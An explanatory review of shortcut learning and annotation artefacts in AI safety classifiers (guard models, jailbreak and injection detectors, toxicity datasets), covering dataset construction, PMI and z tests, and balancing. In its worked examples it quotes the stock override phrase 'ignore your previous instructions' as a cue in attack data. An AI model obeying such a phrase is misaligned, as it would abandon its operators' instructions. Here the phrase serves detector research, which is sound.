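# Dataset shortcuts in safety classifiers: label conventions and annotation artefacts

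## Safety classifiers, their training data and what counts as a shortcut

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Social media platforms use these models to find abusive posts, and companies that run chatbots use them to filter out dangerous requests and replies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of filtering the most widely used defence in production. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting texts, labelling each one, and training a model to reproduce the labels. The model can therefore learn to use anything in the texts that predicts the labels, including features that have little to do with harm, such as a word that the collectors happened to search for. A classifier that relies on these features scores well on test data from the same collection but may misjudge the text it is used on in practice.

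### Types of safety classifier

A toxicity classifier takes a single post or comment and returns one or more scores. Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns eight scores, for qualities such as insult, threat and profanity. OpenAI's Moderation service flags a text when the score for any harm category passes a fixed threshold, as Ji, Liu and colleagues explain in *BeaverTails* (2023).

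A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. It reads a user's prompt, with or without the chatbot's reply, and outputs a label. Meta's Llama Guard was an early example. WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Refusal has a separate label because a reply can be harmless but still wrong, as when someone asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program) and the chatbot declines to discuss violence.

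Some newer guard models write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained such models on explanations from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the dataset's label and asked it to explain why the label applied, so the guards' reasoning still depends on the original labels.

Prompt-attack detectors look for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model will read, such as a web page. They take the prompt or the outside text as input and output a label or a score.

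An activation probe classifies a prompt using a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes the prompt. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant. This gives the score w·h + b, where h is the activations, w is the weights and b is the constant. A high score means "harmful". *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses probes of this kind to detect malicious prompts. They take little extra compute to run because the language model has already done most of the computation.

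### How safety datasets are made

Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, estimate that no more than 3% of tweets are harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain at most about 300 harmful examples. Most collectors search for harmful posts instead. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, searched Twitter for hate terms listed on the website Hatebase. The search led to 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From the tweets that contained a listed term, the team drew about 25,000 at random. Even the harmless tweets in this dataset therefore contain a listed term, which is sometimes a word like "bird" or "charlie".

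Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tried to limit the distortion. They took 87.5% of their tweets at random and filtered the remaining 12.5% for strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from a dictionary of offensive terms. When they compared equal numbers of tweets from the two parts, almost half of the judgments in the filtered part were "abusive" or "hateful", against about 4% in the random part. The filter added harmful examples, as intended, but many of them entered the dataset because they contained an offensive word.

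Paid crowd workers then label the texts under written guidelines. Davidson and colleagues gave their workers a definition of hate speech and warned them that an offensive word alone did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. Three or more workers labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used. Founta and colleagues began with seven labels, found that workers could not tell "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" apart, and reduced the list to four: abusive, hateful, normal and spam.

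Datasets for chatbots often begin with prompts written for the purpose. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, which has two subsets. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), the researchers wrote 100 prompts by hand for one subset and 50 for the other, then had a language model without safety training produce more in the same pattern. They also assigned the harm labels themselves and reported no measure of agreement, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026). For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarize the usage policies of four AI companies, and several of the researchers then wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms.

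Rao and colleagues built much of WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, by generating plain prompts with language models and disguising each one, whether harmful or benign, with a combination of two to seven jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. They also generated benign prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, which makes individual alarming words less useful for predicting the label.

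Replies come from language models too. Rao and colleagues sent each synthetic prompt to several models with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often take harmless replies from models with safety training and harmful replies from models without it. Any phrasing habit that distinguishes the two groups of models will then also distinguish the two labels.

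Models increasingly supply the labels as well. GPT-4 labelled most of the WildGuardMix training replies. In an audit of 500 items, it agreed with the human majority vote on 92% of labels for prompt harm but only 82% for reply harm. For *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), 12 people labelled whole conversations. When they labelled a conversation unsafe, a "jury" of three language models decided whether the reply was also unsafe. The team picked the jury by how well its verdicts correlated with WildGuard's, so WildGuard's labelling patterns may have influenced the Aegis 2.0 training labels.

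Finally, developers merge datasets. A collection such as AdvBench holds only harmful requests, so anyone training a detector on it needs harmless prompts from elsewhere, often from a general set of instructions for chatbots. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* combines whole datasets in this way, using some as benign examples and others as malicious ones. If every prompt from one source is harmful and every prompt from another is harmless, a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the source. Sources are easy to recognise. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, which merges 18 datasets, a classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from reached 96.6%.

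*JailbreakBench* (2024) supplies harmless examples more carefully, pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a benign one written on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. But 18% of its harmful requests come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so datasets with different names are not always independent.

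The following datasets recur in research on shortcuts.

| Dataset | Content | Size | Who set the labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson tweets | Tweets containing terms from a hate lexicon | 24,802 tweets | Crowd workers, at least three per tweet | Davidson and colleagues |
| Founta tweets | Random tweets plus a boosted share with offensive words | 80,000 tweets | Crowd workers, five judgments per tweet | Founta and colleagues |
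| AdvBench | Harmful statements and harmful instructions | About 500 of each | The dataset's authors | *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, 110 of them with images | 510 requests | The dataset's authors | Mazeika and colleagues |
| WildGuardMix | Prompts and replies, mostly synthetic | 86,759 training items; 1,725 prompt-reply pairs for testing | Mostly GPT-4 for training; three people per test pair | Rao and colleagues |
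| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts from existing safety datasets, with generated replies | 34,248 samples | 12 annotators, with a three-model jury for replies | Ghosh and colleagues |
| BeaverTails | Provocative questions with generated answers | 99,734 distinct pairs carrying 333,963 labels | More than 70 crowd workers | Ji and colleagues |

### Conventions, errors, artefacts and shortcuts

A classifier can disagree with a sensible reader for several reasons, and we can use one tweet from the Davidson data to tell them apart: "Why no boycott of racist 'redskins'?" The last word is a slur against Native Americans and was then the name of an American football team. The writer is objecting to it.

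The label convention is the written or unwritten rule that a dataset's makers use to decide what counts as harmful. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean its members. The tweet is not hate speech under that rule. A forum that bans the slur in every use would correctly label the same tweet harmful under its own rule. Datasets often differ in this way. In BeaverTails, for example, each label applies to a question and its answer together, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer counts as safe.

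A labelling error is a label that breaks the dataset's own rule. The crowd workers probably made one when they marked the tweet as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers skimmed it, saw the slur and missed what the tweet meant.

An annotation artefact is a pattern that collection or labelling leaves across many examples, and that predicts the label without being what the label is meant to measure. Suppose a dataset holds 100 tweets with the word "redskins", and 95 of them are abusive because the collectors searched among abusive accounts. The boycott tweet is one of the other five. Even if all 100 labels were right, the word would predict "harmful" 95% of the time because of where the collectors searched, not because of how people generally use the word.

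A shortcut is a decision rule in the classifier that uses such a regularity and fails where the regularity is absent. A model trained on those 100 tweets could learn to flag every text that contains "redskins". It would get 95 of them right and wrongly flag the boycott tweet. On a news site, where most uses of the word might be reports about the team or protests against its name, the same rule would be wrong most of the time. The word is a spurious cue, meaning that it can change without changing the correct label. For example, the boycott tweet is just as harmless if "team names" replaces "redskins".

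An artefact in a dataset makes a shortcut possible, but it doesn't prove that any classifier has taken it. A false alarm on the boycott tweet doesn't prove a shortcut either, since the model may have learned a convention that bans the word, or copied the workers' error.

### Where the ideas came from

The term "annotation artefact" became established through work on natural language inference, a task unrelated to safety. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without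 the premise, a classifier should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time, but this one was right 67.0% of the time.

The explanation lay in how the workers wrote. To contradict a premise quickly, they added words like "nobody" or "never". To produce a neutral sentence they tacked on a purpose, and to produce an entailed one they swapped a specific word for a general one, "dog" for "animal". Gururangan and colleagues found these habits by computing, for each word and label, the pointwise mutual information:

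PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as expected by chance, and it rises as the word becomes more typical of the label. Length also predicted the label, because neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short. Some of the workers' habits may have come from their instructions, since the worked example included the phrases "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

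Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into easy examples, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the model relies heavily on artefacts, although the hard examples may also be harder for legitimate reasons. The researchers stressed that artefacts don't make any individual example incorrect, and that deleting the easy examples can create new artefacts. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a predictor of the other two labels.

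Replacing crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on hypotheses written by language models and again found that classifiers could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that different models produce similar artefacts. This matters for safety datasets because language models now write many of the prompts and replies in them.

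*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups cases like this from across machine learning under the name "shortcut learning". It classifies decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training data, and others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. A shortcut passes both tests and fails only on data from a different source, where the intended rule still works. Testing on examples split off at random from the training data therefore cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

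One of their examples closely resembles the merging of safety datasets. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. A safety classifier that recognises a prompt's source dataset can likewise base its predictions on the share of harmful prompts in that dataset.

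### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 texts, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, and a classifier flags 80 of the harmful texts and 45 of the harmless ones.

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, which here is (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, which is 80 / 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, which is 45 / 900, or 5%.

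F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Precision here is 80 / 125, or 64%, and F1 is 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count the many harmless texts that the classifier correctly did not flag.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to classifiers that output a score and needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

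A single overall score can overstate how well a classifier detects a rare class. *HateCheck* (2020) reports that 5.8% of tweets in the public version of the Davidson data are labelled "hateful", so a program that never flags anything as hateful is right 94.2% of the time. Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision for hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, as AdvBench and HarmBench do, a classifier that flags every prompt achieves perfect recall, and its false positive rate cannot be computed.

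## Theory: why classifiers learn dataset cues, and which cues are spurious

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its errors on labelled examples, and any feature that predicts the label can help. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The word "ignore" appears in 180 of the attacks, in phrases like "ignore your previous instructions", and in 20 of the harmless prompts. Random guessing gets half the labels right on average. A classifier that flags only the prompts containing "ignore" gets 180 attacks and 980 harmless prompts right, or 58% of the dataset.

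Developers usually train classifiers to minimise cross-entropy loss, a finer measure than the error count. For each example the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, a classifier that always gives "harmful" a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit per prompt. If it instead gives 90% for prompts with "ignore" and 46% for the others, which are the actual shares of harmful prompts in this dataset, the average loss falls to about 0.94 bits. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards using the word. The loss falls by the same amount whether attackers really favour the word or the collectors happened to search for it.

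### Why easy cues tend to come first

Most datasets contain several features that predict the label, and a model doesn't always rely on the most reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated artificial datasets with two features. The "core" feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was usually less reliable, but they made it more available by scaling it up in the input. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

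When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times larger in scale, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and adding layers increased the bias. A network could even rely mainly on the less predictive feature if that feature was sufficiently more available. Linear models showed little of this bias. Activation probes are linear but could still show it, because their inputs come from a nonlinear language model that may already represent some features much more strongly than others.

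*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links a feature's availability to variance. In a set of coloured digits, colour accounted for much of the variation between images, and networks learned it early in training. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises as the shortcut becomes more correlated with the label, so availability and predictivity are not fully independent.

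A single word is probably easier to extract than the purpose of a request, which depends on how the words combine. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a simple mathematical version of this contrast in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither predicts the label on its own. The third entry is a cue that matches the label in nearly all examples.

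LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a small neural network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once the network uses the cue to classify most examples correctly and confidently, those examples contribute little to the loss, so further training does little to teach it the real rule. As the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue matches the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the real rule if the cue were absent. However, the proof requires examples where the cue doesn't match the label to become vanishingly rare. When they remain a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule too, without forgetting the cue.

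A network can also learn a feature without using it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), who joined a picture of a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, and a handwritten 1 to a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. But the 2026 analysis of the trained networks' strongest components found that the networks generally learn the vehicle too.

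The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is

description of the rule + N × extra bits per example,

where N is the number of examples and the extra bits measure how far the rule's predictions fall short of the best possible. Suppose a one-word rule takes 50 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a rule based on meaning takes 1,050 bits and wastes 0.1. The one-word rule gives the shorter total until N reaches 2,500, and after that the rule based on meaning does. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched between features much as the theory predicts, on a task with coloured digits.

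Most of this work uses artificial data or images. It gives good reason to expect a text classifier to pick up simple cues early, but we can't use it to predict which words a particular classifier will use.

### Competency problems and the z test

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for deciding which cues are suspect. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no word by itself should carry information about the label. They call such a task a competency problem. With two labels, this means p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

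Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually signals praise, but it can also be negated or used sarcastically, so a competent reader considers the rest of the sentence too. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often reviewers use it sincerely. By this standard, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious.

Gardner and colleagues also model how real datasets come to violate the standard. In their model, a collector draws from an unbiased pool but rejects a fraction r of the harmless examples that contain a certain word. Among the remaining examples with that word, the harmful share is 1/(2 − r), which rises from one half when r is 0 towards 1 as r approaches 1. The 90% share for "ignore" corresponds to rejecting about 89% of the harmless prompts that contain it. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias, because r stays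 the same.

To detect such violations, they use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p − p0) / √( p0(1 − p0) / n )

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of those examples with the label, and p0 is the share the standard requires. For "ignore", n is 200, p is 180/200 = 0.9 and p0 is 0.5. The denominator is about 0.035, so z is about 11.3. When Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, they made the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. With two labels and that many words, the threshold for z would be about 5, well below the value for "ignore".

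Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is log2[0.09 / (0.1 × 0.5)], or about 0.85 bits, for "ignore" and "attack". A word that appears only in attacks has the maximum PMI in this dataset, 1 bit.

The two measures can rank words very differently. Three invented words show how:

| Word | Attacks with the word | Harmless prompts with the word | p | PMI (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
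| "ignore" | 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| "sudo" | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| "you" | 720 | 480 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 6.9 |

PMI ranks "sudo" highest, although two prompts are weak evidence, and "you" lowest, although an imbalance that large across 1,200 prompts is very unlikely to be chance. Researchers who use PMI therefore exclude words below a minimum count, or weight the score by frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) warns that a common frequency-weighted version, local mutual information, favours frequent words too much, and proposes a correction. The z test has a similar weakness, because even a tiny imbalance produces a high z in a large enough dataset.

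Neither measure shows whether a model uses the word. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving trained inference models inputs that contained a single word. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A model trained on SNLI gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was about 2 points. They caution that models may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

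*UNMASK* (2026) instead uses ordinary examples to check whether a classifier relies on a cue. It looks at examples that contain the cue but don't have the label it suggests, such as the 20 harmless prompts with "ignore". If a classifier wrongly flags 12 of those 20 but only 49 of the 980 other harmless prompts, it probably relies on the word. The 20 prompts might be harder to classify for some other reason, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to choose which cues to test by editing texts.

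### A changed base rate is a different problem

The share of prompts containing "ignore" that are attacks depends on how common attacks are overall. Suppose the word still appears in 18% of attacks and 2% of harmless prompts, as in the example, but attacks make up only 1% of traffic. Out of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 are attacks, and 180 of those contain the word. Of the 99,000 harmless prompts, 1,980 contain it. So only 180 of the 2,160 prompts with "ignore" are attacks, or about 8%, compared with 90% in the training data. A filter that flags every prompt with the word would therefore look accurate in training, but most of the prompts it flagged in real traffic would be harmless.

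"Ignore" is still not a spurious cue here, because it is nine times as common in attacks as in harmless prompts, and seeing it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 8%. Only the base rate has changed, and a developer who knows the new rate can correct for it by adjusting the scores or raising the threshold. Suppose instead that the filter moves to a programming forum, where 18% of harmless prompts also contain "ignore" because people ask about ignoring files and warnings. The word is then equally common in attacks and harmless prompts, so it cannot help the filter tell them apart, and no adjustment for the base rate can make it useful.

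The theory in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) covers only shifts that leave the overall share of each label unchanged, because a change in those shares can change a classifier's error even when there is no spurious association.

### Two definitions of "spurious"

Gardner and colleagues' definition is statistical: a word is suspect if its presence predicts the label. Veitch and colleagues define the problem by what happens when part of the text changes. Let Z be a property that shouldn't matter, such as capitalisation, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

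f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A classifier that is invariant to capitalisation gives the same answer to a request in capitals and in lower case.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that the statistical and counterfactual definitions can disagree in both directions. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset mostly praise pizza and criticise sushi. The word "pizza" is then informative because it predicts a positive review, but the label is invariant to it because changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" leaves the review just as positive.

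If a dataset of reviews contains "was great", "was not great", "was awful" and "was not awful" in equal numbers, then "great", "awful" and "not" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the z test would flag none of them. Yet removing "not", or swapping "great" for "awful", reverses the meaning.

Eisenstein also shows that natural data will rarely meet the statistical standard, which requires an exact balance in how people use negation and adjectives. He therefore recommends concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them doesn't change the correct label. Finding these words takes knowledge of the task, because the counts alone don't indicate which changes should affect the label.

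Whether a cue is spurious depends on how the task is defined. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on film reviews that include a score such as "8/10". When the researchers changed the score to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones, 38% of a classifier's predictions flipped. They count the score as an artefact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from the prose. But the score is excellent evidence for someone who only wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film.

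The appropriate statistical check depends on how the data arose. When annotators label existing posts, the text causes the label, but when someone sets out to write a harmful prompt, the intended label causes the text. Veitch and colleagues show that if the label causes the text, the scores of a classifier that is invariant to the cue must have the same distribution with and without the cue among harmful texts, and likewise among harmless ones. If the text causes the label and a common cause links the cue and the label, the scores must have the same distribution with and without the cue across all texts. These conditions generally conflict, and meeting the appropriate one doesn't guarantee invariance. Merged safety datasets often contain both annotated posts and prompts written to order, so a single check of this kind may not suit the whole collection.

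### Words that are real evidence of harm

One objection to the competency standard is that some words really are evidence of harm. If a forum bans a slur in every use, the slur alone determines the label. Gardner and colleagues discuss a similar case in grammar, where a pair of words almost always determines the right answer, and they don't count that pair as an artefact. They also accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Their standard is for testing whether a machine understands language. Developers mainly want a safety classifier to make correct decisions, so for them a high z is a reason to investigate a word, not proof that the classifier should ignore it.

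Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to sort the cases using two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change the label, in texts that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in texts that have neither.

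In "How do I kill my neighbour?", the word "kill" is necessary to make the request harmful, because replacing it with "thank" makes the request harmless. The word isn't sufficient, because "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless. A pair of exclamation marks is neither necessary nor sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature spurious because neither is sufficient, but they want a model to ignore the exclamation marks and read "kill" in context.

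The distinction affects how to test a classifier. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, and sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should flip the label. An invariance test works for exclamation marks. Changing the word "kill" often should change the prediction, so a tester has to keep the word and change its context, which can introduce other difficulties.

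In natural language inference, models tend to answer "entailment" when two sentences share most of their words. Joshi and colleagues found that, on pairs with high overlap but no entailment, the same model was right 56.2% of the time on a specially built test set and 93.6% of the time on pairs from an ordinary one. The special set used grammar that was rare in the ordinary data, so the model's low score there may not be due to overlap alone. Tests that rely on unusual harmless sentences could exaggerate over-defence in the same way.

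### What balancing can and cannot do

An obvious remedy is to balance the data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, describe a common method, which gives each example the weight

P(label) × P(cue) / P(label, cue).

In the "ignore" dataset, each of the 180 attacks containing the word gets a weight of 0.56, and each of the 20 harmless prompts containing it gets a weight of 5. Each group then counts as 100 examples, so the word alone no longer predicts the label. But the classifier still learns harmless uses of "ignore" from only 20 prompts, and the weighting also multiplies the influence of any oddity they share by five.

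Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words across labels is not enough. If the training examples "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, every word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the pairs. It may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

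Balancing pairs of words as well would close that gap, but it could also remove what the model needs to learn. In these four examples, only the pairs predict the label. Adding "very good" with a negative label, and each of the other three with its opposite label, would balance the pairs and leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue more generally that any dataset loses all learnable signal if every combination of words up to the length of its longest text is balanced. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough signal.

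They also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. People rely on default meanings when context is missing, for example by assuming that someone who received a gift is happy. A model without such defaults would understand less. They suggest adding examples with varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, instead of balancing ever more cues. They also suggest letting models abstain when the context is unclear. They make an exception for social bias, where they accept that developers have good reason to stop a model from learning a default. This exception matters for toxicity classifiers that associate a dialect or a group's name with abuse.

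The argument is strongest against balancing everything, and Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that removing some correlations can improve generalisation. Eisenstein's proposal avoids much of the difficulty because it targets only cues that can change without affecting the correct label. Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on artificial cues of this kind. In one experiment, they added coloured noise to images of digits so that the colour predicted the label. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of colour and label from 38% to 84%.

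Their other experiments had mixed results. In one, the model predicted whether readers had found a product review helpful, and the researchers attached artificial endings to common words as the cue. A model trained with only the labels balanced was 65.8% accurate on data like its training data, compared with 57.4% for one trained with the cue balanced too. When the cue no longer predicted the label, the scores were 55.8% and 58.3%, so much of the first model's advantage had come from the cue. When the researchers added a second cue to the digit images and balanced only the first, accuracy still varied widely between groups. Similarly, balancing the word "ignore" would leave other cues in place, such as an email header or a distinctive prompt length.

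Another way to balance a dataset is to edit its examples. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, a set of edited examples is free of single-word artefacts if the edits change the correct label half the time. Suppose writers edit the 200 "ignore" prompts, keeping the word but changing the correct label for half of the attacks and half of the harmless prompts. The edited set has 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. If they change every label instead, it has 20 attacks and 180 harmless prompts, and the word predicts "harmless". The researchers stress that human editors can't fully meet the assumptions, so a team that edits its data should keep checking the word counts.

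### When a source contains only one label

Merging a dataset of attacks with a dataset of ordinary prompts creates an especially strong kind of cue. Call any mark of where a text came from a trace, such as an email header or a habit of punctuation. If the trace carries no further information about harm once we know the source, then

P(harmful | trace) = Σ P(harmful | source) × P(source | trace),

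where the sum runs over all the sources. Suppose all 1,000 attacks come from one dataset and all 1,000 harmless prompts are emails from another, and 400 of the emails contain "Subject:". The word never appears in an attack, so it predicts "harmless" perfectly. Its PMI with that label is the maximum of 1 bit, and its z is 20. The same is true of every trace found only in the emails, apart from rare ones, which have a lower z. Deleting "Subject:" would leave greetings, signatures and line breaks to do the same job. If a trace also appears in other sources, its predictive value is an average across them, weighted by how much of the trace comes from each.

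"Subject:" is spurious under both definitions. It predicts the label, but adding it to an attack doesn't make the attack harmless. Balancing the data by reweighting can't separate the word from the label, because no attacks in the data contain it, so a developer would have to find or write some.

More data from the same sources would not help, and Marty and colleagues' theory suggests that it could make matters worse. A rule that infers the source and then uses that source's share of harmful texts may take many bits to describe, which puts it at a disadvantage in small datasets. As the dataset grows, the rule's extra accuracy outweighs its longer description. The rule gives the best predictions on the merged data, but it can fail on a source outside that data.

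Single-label sources are common. After combining two closely related datasets, *When Benchmarks Lie* had six datasets with only malicious prompts, five with only benign ones and six with both. Mixed sources weaken the cue but don't remove it, because the share of harmful prompts usually still differs between them. A classifier can also use a trace of the source together with the content, because a phrase may indicate harm in one source and not in another. This may partly explain why the classifiers in *When Benchmarks Lie* also did worse on mixed datasets when those datasets were left out of training.

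## Annotator experiments and relabelling studies

A phrase can indicate harm in one dataset but not in another because their annotators followed different labelling rules. Annotators who follow the same rule can also disagree about what it covers. Researchers have measured both effects by having different people label the same texts.

### Guidelines that invite or discourage personal judgement

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which records what annotators personally think, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one rule whatever they think of it. A social media company needs prescriptive labels if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset makers have not chosen between the two, so their labels neither record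 opinion properly nor follow one rule consistently.

Three randomly assigned groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson data as hateful or not hateful. Each group received different instructions.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
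| Control | Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is high when one label is much more common than the other. It is about 67% in the descriptive group, so 73.9% agreement is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

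The control group's results are the most relevant to existing datasets. Its members had a definition of hate speech but agreed with each other no more than people who gave only their opinion, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about. Davidson and colleagues gave their own workers a definition and a warning about offensive words, which was probably closer to the control condition than to the detailed guidelines.

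High agreement shows that annotators applied a rule consistently, but the rule itself may still be a poor one. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators sometimes have to use their own judgement. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators normally don't record which guideline they relied on for each text. Someone who later finds a surprising label in the dataset therefore can't easily tell whether it follows a rule, reflects a personal judgement or is a mistake.

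### Telling annotators about a writer's dialect

Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) studied labels for African American English, a group of US English varieties common among Black speakers but not limited to them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts their finding that surface markers of the dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive.

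In one experiment, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to label it offensive. The tweets were the same with and without this information, so their wording alone can't account for the original labels.

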